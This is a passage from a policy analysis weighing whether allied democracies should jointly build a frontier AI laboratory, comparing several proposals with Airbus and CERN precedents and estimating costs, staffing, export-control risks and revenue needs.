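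| Leicht | The EU, Canada and Australia, with the UK, Japan and South Korea invited | Its scientific founders, with a senior liaison from each government | A company in which the governments hold shares | Members first; outside funders one level below, without full votes |

Belfield's partnership would give allies a share in frontier AI but little protection from Washington, because the computing clusters would be on American soil and guarded by American security services. Belfield compares the arrangement to the F-35 fighter programme, in which foreign partners join at one of three levels that determine how much technology they receive and how soon. In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey from that programme for buying a Russian air-defence system, even though Turkey had paid into the programme and made parts for the aircraft.

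Belfield describes two options for access: holding a copy of the weights or using the model online. Holding the weights would be safer for an ally, because the US government could end online access within hours, as it did in June.

The partnership could also leave buyers with fewer suppliers. If it succeeded, chipmakers would sell it their newest chips first, perhaps exclusively, and private developers would have to join or build smaller models. Belfield accepts that this could reduce the field "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". That may suit Belfield's main aims of safety and security, but it would work against diversification.

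The three proposals that leave out the United States disagree about what to do with existing developers. Tan and colleagues would build on companies such as Mistral and Cohere. Leicht would absorb their teams but discard their structures and brands, because he thinks leading researchers regard the companies as failures. He is probably right that a coalition of such companies would struggle to attract people from OpenAI or Anthropic. But his approach would take years to produce anything better, and it would weaken the bloc's existing suppliers in the meantime.

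They also disagree about how big the first step should be. Tan and colleagues suggest that ten people could build a first product from existing open models in three months. The project would start with two laboratories and add others later. Leicht thinks a project that stops short of the frontier is not worth a joint effort. Abecassis and colleagues take a middle position and argue that even a failed attempt would leave behind trained staff, data and computing centres. That is true, although a government could get the same things more cheaply by paying for them directly.

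All three designs would keep politicians out of technical decisions. Tan and colleagues would ban permanent national quotas for contributions and plan from the start for an orderly shutdown if the company did not deliver. In Leicht's design, each country appoints a "czar" of roughly ministerial rank, supported by a small expert team. The czar explains the project to the government and the government's firm limits to the project, but has no role in running the laboratory. Limiting political control in this way could speed up the research, but governments paying most of the cost may not accept it for long.

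### Whether the researchers would come

Abecassis and colleagues base much of their optimism on the 87 top researchers with ties outside the United States and China. They took the 100 most-cited people whose Google Scholar profiles were tagged "machine learning" on 25 October 2025, then used public biographies to count those who came from, or worked in, a country other than those two.

The total could therefore be 80 people who already work elsewhere and seven emigrants in the United States, or 30 and 57. Recruitment would be quite different in these two cases, but the published figure doesn't separate the two groups. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a shorter version of the argument, nevertheless says that countries outside the duopoly have "a majority of the world's top researchers".

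The list is also a poor guide to who can build a frontier model. Citations build up over a career, so they favour researchers who wrote famous older papers over engineers who trained last year's best models and could publish little about it. Some of the 87 may come from countries outside the bloc, such as India or Iran.

Leicht starts with staffing, estimating that the project would need about seven founders, 150 senior researchers and 3,000 other technical staff, most of them from the leading laboratories. These recruits would bring their former employers' methods with them, in what Leicht calls "somewhat legal industrial espionage". Because companies increasingly divide their secrets among separate teams, a coalition that spends two years negotiating might recruit people who know much less than recruits would today.

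Abecassis and colleagues think a responsible public project would attract researchers who dislike the secrecy of the leading companies, and it probably would attract some. But researchers who care about the mission will also ask whether the laboratory has enough chips to carry it out, and those who join early will have to trust that it will.

People who already live in the bloc may be easier to recruit. Mistral's three founders left American companies, but they had been working in those companies' Paris offices, so they did not have to move to another country.

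The largest such group is probably at Google DeepMind in London. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* describes DeepMind as the only leading Western frontier laboratory outside the United States. Google bought the company in 2014, and its founders then spent years negotiating for more independence. Google ended those talks in 2021, according to the Wall Street Journal, and merged DeepMind with its Californian AI group in 2023.

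Britain gets tax revenue, skilled jobs and experienced researchers from the laboratory, but Google decides who can use the Gemini models and must obey American export controls. The June order against Anthropic covered its foreign staff, so a similar order to Google could bar British researchers in London from a model they helped build.

Since 2022 British ministers have been able to block foreign takeovers of AI companies on national security grounds, but Google already owned DeepMind by then. A shared laboratory could still open an office in London and hire DeepMind's staff. It would have to wait for some of them, because Google has reportedly used contracts that stop people from joining a competitor for up to a year.

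### What Airbus and CERN had that an AI laboratory would lack

Airbus is the most encouraging precedent because it eventually overtook its American competitors. In the 1960s, each European country's aircraft makers were too small to compete with Boeing. France and West Germany agreed in 1969 to build one airliner together, the A300, and Spain soon joined. Governments lent much of the development money, and the countries divided the work. Tan and colleagues emphasise that Airbus also met a clear market need. The A300 was the first wide-body airliner with only two engines, which made it cheaper to run on shorter routes.

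Airbus took a long time to succeed. The A300 entered service in 1974 and sold so badly that in 1977 Airbus lent four to an American airline, Eastern, free for six months. Eastern then ordered 23. Airbus first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003, 34 years after the founding agreement.

Airbus could survive that slow start because an airliner stays useful for decades, much longer than a frontier model. If the cost of the leading training run kept growing 2.4-fold a year, it would rise about 80-fold in the five years Airbus took to put its first aircraft into service. A laboratory that budgeted for today's frontier would be far behind by its first release.

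Tan and colleagues acknowledge this difference in an appendix, along with two others. Airbus sold to a few airlines, many of them state-owned, so governments could help to guarantee orders, whereas AI companies sell to millions of users. Airbus also had no free competitors in 1970, but people can now download free AI models that are nearly as good as the leading ones. The bloc's governments could promise to buy a shared laboratory's models for their own use, but most private customers would compare them with cheaper alternatives.

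Dividing the work between countries also caused trouble. In 2006 engineers found that wiring made in Hamburg for the A380 did not fit the aircraft in Toulouse, partly because the two sites used different versions of the same design software. The problem helped delay the aircraft by about two years. An AI laboratory that assigned data work to one country, initial training to another and testing to a third could have similar problems, and a two-year delay would put it several generations of models behind.

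Airbus also relied on American parts, including General Electric engines for the first A300s. In 1972 the US government refused General Electric a licence to share the core of a military engine with its French partner, Snecma, for a new airliner engine. The two countries' presidents settled the matter the next year, on terms that kept production of the core in the United States. Belfield cites the resulting engine, the CFM56, as an example of successful cooperation, but the cooperation succeeded only because both presidents wanted it to go ahead.

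CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, is the usual model for sharing scientific equipment. By the late 1940s particle accelerators were becoming too expensive for any one European country. The physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a joint laboratory in 1949, and twelve states signed its convention in 1953. In 1959 CERN switched on what was briefly the world's most powerful accelerator. Each member state has one vote on CERN's council and pays roughly in proportion to its national income.

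Belfield draws a useful lesson from CERN, whose members approved each larger machine only after the previous one had worked, so none had to commit to the full cost at the outset. An AI partnership could approve the purchase of each generation of chips in the same way, which would mean a decision every year or two.

But CERN's members have little reason to fear one another. Its convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results, so no country gains much by leaving with a secret or by denying the results to others. A frontier model is useful for both cyber defence and attack, so a shared AI laboratory would have to guard the model's weights against theft. Belfield thinks this makes CERN a poor template, and expects strict security to slow research and put off recruits. CERN also moves more slowly than frontier AI. It approved its largest accelerator in 1994 and started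 it in 2008, and the machine is still the most powerful in the world.

### Leicht's coercion shield

All three proposals for a laboratory without the United States depend on American chips. Leicht doubts that a government willing to restrict models would keep selling chips to a project designed to match them. He therefore proposes a "coercion shield", under which members would withhold things the American AI industry needs if Washington stopped selling chips to the laboratory. The most important are extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips and are made only by the Dutch company ASML. Members could also withhold raw materials, and memory chips if South Korea or Japan joined.

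Leicht gives two reasons why this might work better than the usual talk of using ASML as a weapon. The whole coalition would have agreed to it beforehand, so the Netherlands would not stand alone. And the threat is aimed partly at Nvidia, which depends on those supplies and has influence in Washington. The demand itself is modest, since the United States would only have to keep selling chips.

An American embargo would stop the laboratory's next delivery of chips, but refusing to sell new EUV machines in response would reduce chip production only gradually, because factories could keep using the machines they already had. ASML could act faster by withdrawing maintenance and spare parts, but most of its EUV machines are in Taiwan and South Korea, so the first companies to suffer would be TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix. South Korea is also one of the countries Leicht hopes to recruit.

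Washington could respond in kind, because ASML makes the light source for its EUV machines in San Diego. It could also put pressure on trade and military cooperation, as Leicht expects. Trade pressure has a precedent in 2019, when the United States put tariffs on European aircraft, wine and cheese after the World Trade Organization ruled that Airbus had received illegal subsidies.

The Netherlands recently saw how quickly such a dispute can spread. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. Within days China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and carmakers around the world began running short of basic chips. The Dutch suspended their order in November. Since they retreated over cheap car components, they might not hold out in a dispute with the ally that helps to defend them.

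The shield might deter an embargo at first, but its protection would probably weaken as the laboratory improved. Leicht assumes that Americans would tolerate a project they did not expect to succeed, but American security agencies would have a stronger reason to stop it once it produced a model close to the frontier. Members that committed their best bargaining asset to protecting one laboratory could also no longer use it to negotiate access to American models. Leicht calls the shield "a highly risky bet", and Brookings opposes using this mutual dependence as a threat at all.

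A future embargo might affect chips the laboratory already owned. Belfield describes a possible security feature that would make a chip slow down or stop unless it kept receiving a signed electronic approval. The feature is meant to disable smuggled chips and still needs research. If American law ever required it on exported chips, allied buyers could no longer be sure that the chips they had installed would keep running.

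### Keeping the members in

The United States could undermine the laboratory just by persuading one important member to leave. Leicht imagines Washington offering Britain large investments in data centres and an exemption from export controls. He also doubts that Britain, South Korea or Japan would reliably join, because they depend on American security guarantees. Belfield makes the same point about East Asian allies, and considers a project without the United States clearly second-best for them.

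Britain was one of the three original partners in Airbus but withdrew in 1969, before anything had been built, because it doubted that the aircraft would sell. The project survived because the British company Hawker Siddeley stayed on to make the wings, partly with West German money, and Britain rejoined ten years later. A shared AI laboratory could protect itself similarly by employing researchers directly, so that they could stay if their government left.

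To deter members from leaving, Leicht proposes that they hand over most of their money, staff and infrastructure early, so that a government that left would lose what it had put in. This would work well for cash, but less well for a data centre, because the country that hosts the chips can keep them, or for ASML's machines, because the Dutch government still controls their export. The laboratory would do better to spread its chips over several countries and keep a full copy of its models in each, although this would make training slower and the models easier to steal.

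Committing to the project also conflicts with the caution taxpayers might want. If members can review it after every generation of chips, as Belfield suggests, they can stop paying for a failure, but each review also gives the United States a chance to draw a member away with a better offer.

### One more supplier or a more diverse supply

A shared laboratory would be one supplier, however many governments paid for it. How much security it added would depend on who could stop it. The table uses the same invented probabilities as before, a 2% annual chance that a company fails and a 4% chance that any one government orders a cut-off. It is for a laboratory with three member governments and treats all events as independent.

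| Who can stop the laboratory | Chance that it stops in a year | Chance that it and an American provider both stop |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three governments | 13.3% | 0.79% |
| Any two acting together | 2.5% | 0.15% |
| Only all three together | 2.0% | 0.12% |
| For comparison: an ordinary provider under one government | 5.9% | 0.35% |

A shared laboratory is less reliable than a national company if every member can veto its operation, but more reliable if stopping it takes a majority. Abecassis and colleagues suggest a reason to expect greater reliability, since members with different interests would find it hard to agree to withhold a model. The founders should write rules that require a vote to stop the service but no vote to continue it.

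Two separate allied providers under different governments would still be safer than any version of the shared laboratory, since adding them to an American provider cuts the risk to about 0.02%. The case for sharing is therefore that separate companies could not afford to get close enough to the frontier.

Some of the designs would make the supply of models less diverse. Leicht proposes buying out roughly half of the existing sector, including teams from Mistral and Cohere. Tan and colleagues propose keeping a separate company or laboratory in each country, but all would adapt models from the same initial training. A hidden flaw in the shared model, or a long delay to the next one, would affect every national version at once. The bloc would get more diversity by keeping at least one independent developer outside the project, even one with weaker models.

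### What governments have agreed so far

Canada and Germany formed a Digital Alliance in December 2025 that includes work on large language models and new algorithms (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany deepen their collaboration on advanced technologies*, 2025). Larger groups have found it easier to agree on oversight. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).

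The first commitment to a shared laboratory came on 2 December 2026. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). It combines public computing capacity with private investment. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at over €1 billion and the expected start of work in the second quarter of 2027. Private partners have promised €800 million of this funding over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026).

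The computing time is substantial by European standards. An automated news summary, Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), gives it as 100 million chip-hours a year, about 17 times what Mistral used to train Large 4. If the chips were as fast as H100s and ran at the 35% efficiency assumed earlier, a year's allocation would provide:

100 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 × 0.35 ≈ 1.3 × 10^26 operations.

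A single model trained with all of the computing time would just pass the threshold of 10^26. But EFAI is a non-profit research laboratory that will explore new designs, such as world models, which learn to predict how physical surroundings change. Its researchers will presumably divide the time among many experiments.

EFAI thus follows the exploratory part of the plan by Abecassis and colleagues more closely than it follows Leicht's. Leicht considers exploratory research worthwhile but unlikely to succeed, because a company with far more chips is more likely to find a new approach first. EFAI's openness adds to the problem, since American and Chinese developers could apply a published breakthrough at a larger scale within months. The seven governments would benefit most if a European developer had the chips to use the discovery at the same time, but EFAI's budget does not pay for those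 chips.

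## A $500 billion budget for one frontier developer

A shared laboratory that tried to match OpenAI or Anthropic would need far more than the roughly €1 billion in funding behind EFAI. Leicht puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years, with almost three-quarters going on chips, data centres and payments to maintain voters' support. The allied democracies could afford this but could not expect to earn the money back from their own markets. Each further provider would add between $90 billion and $500 billion.

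### Adding up the lines

Leicht prices each part separately and rounds the total. The table adds a low and a high case, based on the checks described below it.

| Four-year cost, $ billion | Leicht's figure | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | 275–300 | 200 | 390 |
| Computing until they open | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Energy | 13 | 13 | 26 |
| Staff | 65 | 37 | 65 |
| Buying existing companies | 25 | 25 | 44 |
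| Foreign AI agents | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Political support | 80 | 40 | 160 |
| **Total** | **486–511** | **343** | **713** |

The largest budget item pays for about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips and 5–6 gigawatts of data centres to hold them. Leicht estimated the number of chips by assuming that the laboratory would need about as much computing power as one major American developer had already scheduled. The laboratory would serve fewer customers than that developer but might do more research. Leicht says that he is no expert on chips and data centres and that his numbers "might be off by a lot".

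Leicht's price works out at $92,000–100,000 per chip, including the building. Woodward and Rogoyski put a one-gigawatt AI data centre at just under $40 billion, so five gigawatts would cost about $200 billion, the low case. Three million Blackwell chips equal about 7.5 million H100s, nearly seven times the capacity of Colossus 2. At that site's price per unit of capacity, they would cost $242 billion, which falls between the low case and Leicht's estimate. Leicht deliberately allows for a premium because the laboratory would be new to building data centres and would bid against the world's richest companies for scarce chips. The high case adds a 30% overrun to the top of his range.

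The energy budget is probably too low, though correcting it would barely change the total. It includes $3 billion for electricity and $10 billion for grid connections and power stations. If the data centres grew steadily from nothing to 5.5 gigawatts over four years, they would use about 96 million megawatt-hours. That electricity would cost $7 billion at $70 per megawatt-hour, roughly the American price assumed earlier for the gigafactories, or $16 billion at the European price of about $170.

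Staff costs consist of $2.5 billion for seven founders, $10 billion for 150 senior researchers, $40 billion for 3,000 other technical staff and $10 billion to compensate recruits for shares they would forfeit by leaving their employers. The figure for senior researchers is inconsistent with Leicht's assumption of $5–8 million a year for each, which would bring the total for 150 people to $3–4.8 billion over four years.

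The $40 billion implies an average of $3.3 million a year for each of the other 3,000. Leicht reasons that a public laboratory would have to pay in cash what American companies pay in shares. OpenAI's share-based pay exceeded $2.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 (龙, 2026, *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局*), so Leicht's figure is high but not absurd. The low case halves it and corrects the budget line for senior researchers.

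Existing companies have become more expensive since June, when $25 billion seemed enough to buy roughly half of the sector. Investors now value Mistral at about $24 billion, and press reports put Cohere at about $20 billion after its merger. Buying both outright would cost about $44 billion.

The laboratory would also need computing power for the year or two before its own data centres opened. The budget allows $25 billion to take over public supercomputers and rent whatever else is available. This equals 20 months of the rent Anthropic pays for xAI's Colossus. The $3 billion for American coding agents would cover 18 months, at about $630,000 per employee per year. The main doubt about this item is whether any American company would sell them.

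The figure for political support is the weakest. Leicht gives no calculation for it, so the table halves and doubles it. The money, which he calls "effectively a package of bribes", would fund help with power bills, cheaper electricity for industry, and payments to regions that host data centres and to people who lose out. It comes to about $150 for each inhabitant of the EU, Canada and Australia. Governments might have paid for some of these measures anyway, particularly cheaper power for industry.

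The budget has no separate line for expert-written training data, for guarding the models against theft or for cost overruns. It leaves out interest, which would be $17.5 billion a year if governments borrowed $500 billion at 3.5%. It also covers only four years, after which the oldest chips would need replacing, although Leicht expects the subsidies to continue well beyond that.

In an interview with Tom Reed in June, Leicht estimated that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion to the project's cost. This is consistent with a forecast by Abecassis and colleagues that the cost of the leading computing cluster will grow 1.9-fold a year. Six months of growth at that rate would add 38%, or about $109 billion, to the cost of chips alone. Six months have passed since the interview, so by Leicht's estimate the project would now cost about $600 billion.

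### Why other estimates are so much smaller

Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run of 2028 will cost $6.6 billion and the leading cluster $20.6 billion. Leicht's budget is 24 times the larger figure, but the budget and the projections measure different things.

The cost of a training run covers electricity and a share of the machines' price, based on how much of their working life the run uses. The cost of a cluster is the full price of the machines. One cluster can do many runs, so adding the two figures would count the same chips twice. A programme also has to pay for staff, research and new clusters as old ones fall behind.

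Extending the projection to 2030 shows how a programme gets so expensive. A developer that bought a leading cluster every year from 2027 to 2030 would spend:

$10.8 billion + $20.6 billion + $39.1 billion + $74.3 billion ≈ $145 billion.

That is about half of what Leicht budgets for chips and data centres. The other half would be available for experiments and for the coding agents that he expects to do most of the work at a frontier developer by 2027.

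The growth rates themselves are uncertain. The projection for training runs uses 2.4-fold a year, the average since 2016. Woodward and Rogoyski also give a faster rate, 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Starting from $480 million in 2025, the leading run of 2028 would then cost:

$0.48 billion × 3.5³ ≈ $20.6 billion.

That is three times the projection, and happens to equal the projected price of a whole cluster. Abecassis and colleagues project $1.15 billion for 2026, but report that Amodei has predicted runs of $5–10 billion as early as that year. Woodward and Rogoyski, however, think growth may be slowing because power, capital and data are becoming harder to find than chips. They cite projections of $1–3 billion per model for late 2027, which fit the slower rate.

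In 2024, Belfield predicted AI costs in ranges that each span a factor of ten. Each generation of models costs about ten times as much to train as the last, and a cluster costs about ten times as much as a training run. For a sixth generation in OpenAI's numbering, Belfield predicted $1–10 billion for a run and $10–100 billion for a cluster. For a seventh, the ranges were $10–100 billion and $100 billion to $1 trillion. The 2028 projections fall in the sixth generation, and Leicht's $300 billion for chips falls in the seventh. Ranges this wide are hard to get wrong, but they suggest that a frontier developer could plausibly spend $300 billion on chips one generation after the 2028 projections.

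Belfield also compares the cost of a future cluster with that of the F-35 fighter, giving $400 billion as the fighter's initial research and development cost. In fact, roughly that amount covers both developing the aircraft and buying the whole American fleet, with the spending spread over several decades. Governments can commit to such sums, but have rarely done so for a four-year project with one product.

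### What the leading companies spend

OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). For 2026, it expects to burn $45 billion of cash on revenue of $35 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*). If it collects all that revenue in cash, it will pay out about $80 billion in 2026. The same calculation for 2027, with a burn of $40 billion on revenue of $105 billion, gives $145 billion, more than Leicht's annual average of $125 billion.

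Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026, according to the investor research site Sacra. More than half of that came in the third quarter, partly because the company bought $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity. AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026) puts the company's future commitments at $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months and nearly half due before the end of 2030. Anthropic thus expects to spend somewhat under $450 billion on computing in a little over four years. It could end up spending less, because about $214 billion of the $895.4 billion depends on conditions or comes with a right to terminate.

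Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $51.4 billion on capital investment in the third quarter and would need to spend another $63–73 billion in the fourth to meet its plan (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). That would be about as much in six months as Leicht's laboratory would spend in a year. But much of Alphabet's equipment runs its search engine, YouTube and its cloud customers' software.

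Capital investment alone can be a misleading measure of what a developer spends on computing. Anthropic's was only $482 million in the first half of 2026 because it mostly rents computing power from companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). A public laboratory that bought the same number of chips would appear to spend far more. Renting is not necessarily less risky than buying, since Anthropic must pay 70% of the $630 billion in its main contracts whether or not it uses the capacity.

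OpenAI told investors in February to expect a computing bill of about $600 billion, and by July it had raised that forecast to $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Leicht based his figure of 3 million chips on what an American developer had scheduled by June, so it may already be too low.

### What the members could afford

The core members of Leicht's coalition, the EU, Canada and Australia, have a combined GDP of about $25 trillion and would pay 0.5% of it, or $125 billion, a year. If the UK, Japan and South Korea joined, combined GDP would be about $35 trillion and the share would fall below 0.4%.

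The sum is much larger relative to their defence budgets. The EU, Canada and Australia together spend a little over $500 billion a year on defence, and the laboratory would cost about a quarter as much each year. Its annual cost would also exceed the entire seven-year budget of Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, which is €95.5 billion.

Abecassis and colleagues argue that no single middle power could sustain a frontier programme "short of shifting into a war-time type of economy". By Leicht's figures, this is an exaggeration for the largest middle powers, since the programme would cost Germany about 2.5% of its GDP and Japan about 3%, which is in the range of a peacetime defence budget. It would cost Canada over 5% and Australia about 7%, which no government is likely to propose. If the members split the cost by GDP, Germany would pay about $25 billion a year and Canada about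 $11 billion. By comparison, Canada's recent investment in Cohere is a single payment of up to $1.14 billion.

These governments have committed larger sums in emergencies. The EU's pandemic recovery fund was worth €750 billion in 2018 prices, and Germany alone approved a €200 billion package against high energy prices in 2022. Leicht also likens his total to Germany's special debt packages. The largest of these, a €500 billion infrastructure fund created in 2025, is similar in size but runs for twelve years. It pays for railways and bridges that will last for decades, whereas the chips would be out of date before the loans used to buy them fell due.

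Borrowing together could make this somewhat easier. Belfield suggests that lenders might charge less interest if several governments each made a smaller bet than if one government made a huge one. But political willingness is a bigger obstacle than credit. Leicht told Reed that the democracies could afford $500 billion on paper, but that "there is probably no treasury in the world right now" that would happily buy a share. Voters could see the emergency during the pandemic, whereas a laboratory would need the money before most of them had noticed a problem.

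### The cost of a second and a third provider

Most supporters of diversification want more than one allied provider. Leicht prices only one, but his budget lines allow a rough estimate for others. Each provider would need $93 billion for its own staff, foreign agents and acquired companies. The rest of the cost depends on how much the providers share.

Except in the top row, the table assumes that one package of political support is enough for all the developers. "Shared training block" means that a third of each developer's chips are for large training runs that take no more than four months a year, so up to three developers can take turns on the same million chips. The other two-thirds run experiments and agents all year.

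| Four-year cost, $ billion | One provider | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything separate | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Separate data centres, one political package | 500 | 920 | 1,340 |
| Shared training block | 500 | 820 | 1,140 |
| One set of 3 million chips, divided equally | 500 | 590 | 680 |

Sharing just the training block saves only about $100 billion per extra provider, because each developer needs most of its chips all the time. Three providers sharing this way would cost the EU, Canada and Australia about 1.1% of GDP a year.

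Dividing a single set of chips is much cheaper, but it slows each developer's research. A laboratory with half the chips would find new methods at 71% of full speed, according to the formula used earlier, and one with a third would manage 58%. Such a slowdown is a serious handicap for an organisation that starts out behind. Having several teams try different ideas might make up for part of it, as South Korea's contest suggests.

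If developers shared data centres, one host government could also stop all of them from operating, unless the developers spread the sites over several countries and could serve their customers from any site.

### The revenue it would need

A provider covers its fixed costs from its gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying to serve its customers. The revenue it needs is therefore:

revenue = fixed cost ÷ gross margin.

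In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of $5.7 billion and a gross margin of 39%, and it spent $8.6 billion on research and development, according to 龙. At that margin, it would have needed $22 billion in revenue to cover research and development alone, nearly four times its actual revenue. The investment research firm PitchBook (2026) estimated Anthropic's margin in the second quarter at about 44%.

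The table uses margins of 40% and, more optimistically, 60%. The second row excludes one-time costs, such as acquisitions and political support, but includes chips, salaries and electricity. The near-frontier figure comes from a calculation below. Leicht's budget is mainly for research, so the chips needed to serve many customers would add to these fixed costs.

| | Fixed cost per year | Revenue needed at 40% margin | Revenue needed at 60% margin |
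|---|---|---|---|
| Leicht's full budget | $125 billion | $313 billion | $208 billion |
| Recurring costs only | $86 billion | $214 billion | $143 billion |
| A near-frontier provider | $5 billion | $12.5 billion | $8.3 billion |

There is no good estimate of what the democratic bloc will spend on frontier AI, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue gives a rough idea. Together they earned about $27 billion worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, or $108 billion at an annual rate. The bloc, which includes the UK, Japan and South Korea, produces about 30% of the world's output. If it accounts for a quarter of the two companies' sales, they earn about $27 billion a year there, less than a tenth of the revenue the full budget would require at a 40% margin.

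The market is growing fast. PitchBook calculated that Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May made sense only if its revenue reached $345–450 billion in 2030. If Anthropic and OpenAI are each on course for $400 billion that year, and a quarter of their combined revenue would come from the bloc, the bloc's business would be worth $200 billion. An allied laboratory that won a third of this business would earn about $67 billion. At a 40% margin, it would have $27 billion to cover fixed costs of $86 billion or more.

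Leicht accepts that the laboratory might need protection from American competitors at first, with governments steering companies towards its models. This would raise its revenue, but those companies might have to use a worse or more expensive model. He also hopes for exports to countries that trust neither Washington nor Beijing.

A frontier developer can sometimes cover its costs. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, before the short-term computing purchases led to a loss in the third. But it was selling one of the world's best models to customers everywhere, including, by Tully's account, 11,900 businesses that each spend over $100,000 a year. A new laboratory would not have those customers, and for its first two years it would not have a model of that quality either.

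If the project succeeded, the public would own a valuable company. According to Dina, the stock market values Anthropic at $1.4 trillion. If the laboratory reached that value, even a 36% chance of success would justify spending $500 billion. A latecomer with a smaller market would probably be worth far less. At a fifth of Anthropic's value, even certain success would return little more than half the money.

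### Is frontier AI a natural monopoly?

Economists call an industry a natural monopoly if one company can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. Abecassis and colleagues see signs of this in frontier AI, because training is very expensive and serving another user is comparatively cheap. If F is the annual fixed cost, c the cost of serving one user and Q the number of users, then n equally good companies together spend:

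nF + cQ.

Every extra company adds F to the bloc's costs without serving anyone new. With F between $86 billion and $125 billion, three frontier providers would cost the bloc $172–250 billion a year more than one, unless they shared their chips. If their models were similar, they would also cut prices towards c to win customers, leaving little to pay for training, and the weakest would eventually close or sell itself to a rival.

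Abecassis and colleagues use this argument to oppose relying on fast followers and to support one pooled laboratory. It is an equally strong argument against having several allied providers, which is the goal of diversification.

The industry doesn't yet look like a monopoly, however. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have models of similar quality, and Anthropic, the youngest of the three, had higher revenue than OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an internal Google memo, leaked in 2023, which argued that leading developers have "no moat", meaning nothing that would stop a rival from overtaking them. High serving costs also limit the advantage of being the biggest. OpenAI spends about 61 cents of every dollar it earns on serving users, whereas a water company with its pipes in place can supply another household for very little.

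The world market can therefore support at least three frontier companies, as long as investors keep covering OpenAI's losses. The bloc's market is perhaps a quarter as large and the American companies already hold most of it, so the objection is much stronger there. Governments often deal with natural monopolies by having companies share the expensive part and compete over the rest, as when several train operators use the same track. For AI, this would mean sharing data centres and perhaps initial training, while separate companies adapt and sell the models. This would save a lot of money, but the companies would all depend on the same machines, and their models might inherit the same flaws.

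### Whether it has to pay for itself

Leicht would treat the laboratory as "a vital defence contractor" that might also become a commercial success. Nobody expects an army to break even, and he thinks nobody should expect it of a frontier laboratory that protects its members from coercion. This is a fair answer to anyone who judges the project as a business, but defence ministries must still choose how to spend their money, and $125 billion a year would pay for many air defences or cyber specialists.

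The invented probabilities used earlier give a rough test. There, a first allied provider reduced the yearly risk of losing all frontier models by 3.7 percentage points. On that benefit alone, $125 billion a year would be worth paying only if such a loss would cost the bloc at least:

$125 billion ÷ 0.037 ≈ $3.4 trillion.

That is about 13% of the annual output of the EU, Canada and Australia. A second allied provider reduced the risk by only a third of a percentage point. Even at the lowest price in the table above, $93 billion over four years, a second provider would be justified only if the loss it guards against were at least about $7 trillion. If the purpose of a second frontier laboratory is to stop one ally from controlling the supply, governments could probably do that more cheaply through the rules of a shared laboratory.

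Leicht supposes that frontier models will become so powerful that a country without one is at the mercy of those that have them. His case doesn't rest on losses of the kind seen in June 2026. If he is right, it is easy to imagine a loss of several trillion dollars and a risk of coercion above 4% a year. The loss would be far smaller if AI turns out to be more like cloud computing, which is important but sold by many companies at varying quality.

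Staying near the frontier costs much less, because the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. After a year, a developer needs about 35% as much. The leading run of 2027 should cost about $2.8 billion on the projection by Abecassis and colleagues, so in 2028 a follower could match it for:

$2.8 billion × 0.35 ≈ $1 billion.

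That is about 15% of the cost of the leading run in 2028. If experiments, failed runs and salaries cost four times as much as the follower's own run, the follower would need about $5 billion a year in total. Three such companies would cost $60 billion over four years, about an eighth of the $500 billion budget for one frontier developer.

The estimate assumes that followers can still learn the methods that make training cheaper. The factor of four is also a guess. If it were nine, each follower would cost $10 billion a year, and three of them would still cost less than a quarter of Leicht's budget.

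Even a $5 billion follower would struggle to cover its costs, because it would compete with Chinese models that are free to download. At a 20% margin, it would need revenue of $25 billion a year, nearly as much as Anthropic and OpenAI are assumed to earn in the whole bloc today. The earlier example valued the security a follower provides at about $1.85 billion a year, for buyers who would not use a Chinese model instead. If governments paid that much, customers would have to cover the remaining $3.15 billion, which would require revenue of about $7.9 billion at a 40% margin. By comparison, Mistral expects to reach an annual revenue rate of $1 billion this month.

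## Buying guaranteed access instead of building

Most critics of an allied frontier developer agree that allies need frontier AI, but they would rather buy it from American companies with firmer guarantees of access and keep a modest backup at home. Judging by rough figures from Woodward and Rogoyski, the backup might cost one country about $300 million over four years, compared with $500 billion for a shared frontier laboratory. The backup could prevent much of the harm from a cut-off. The guarantees are the weaker part of the plan, because no existing agreement protected anyone in June 2026.

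### Data centres in return for access

Leicht, who estimated the laboratory's cost, also makes a detailed case for importing. He argues that middle powers need models about as good as their rivals'. With worse models, he expects companies to lose business and government agencies to struggle with a flood of AI-written filings and legal challenges. These countries will also face attackers with near-frontier tools. But he thinks they cannot build such models, because the data centres that will decide the next few years of the race are already under way elsewhere.

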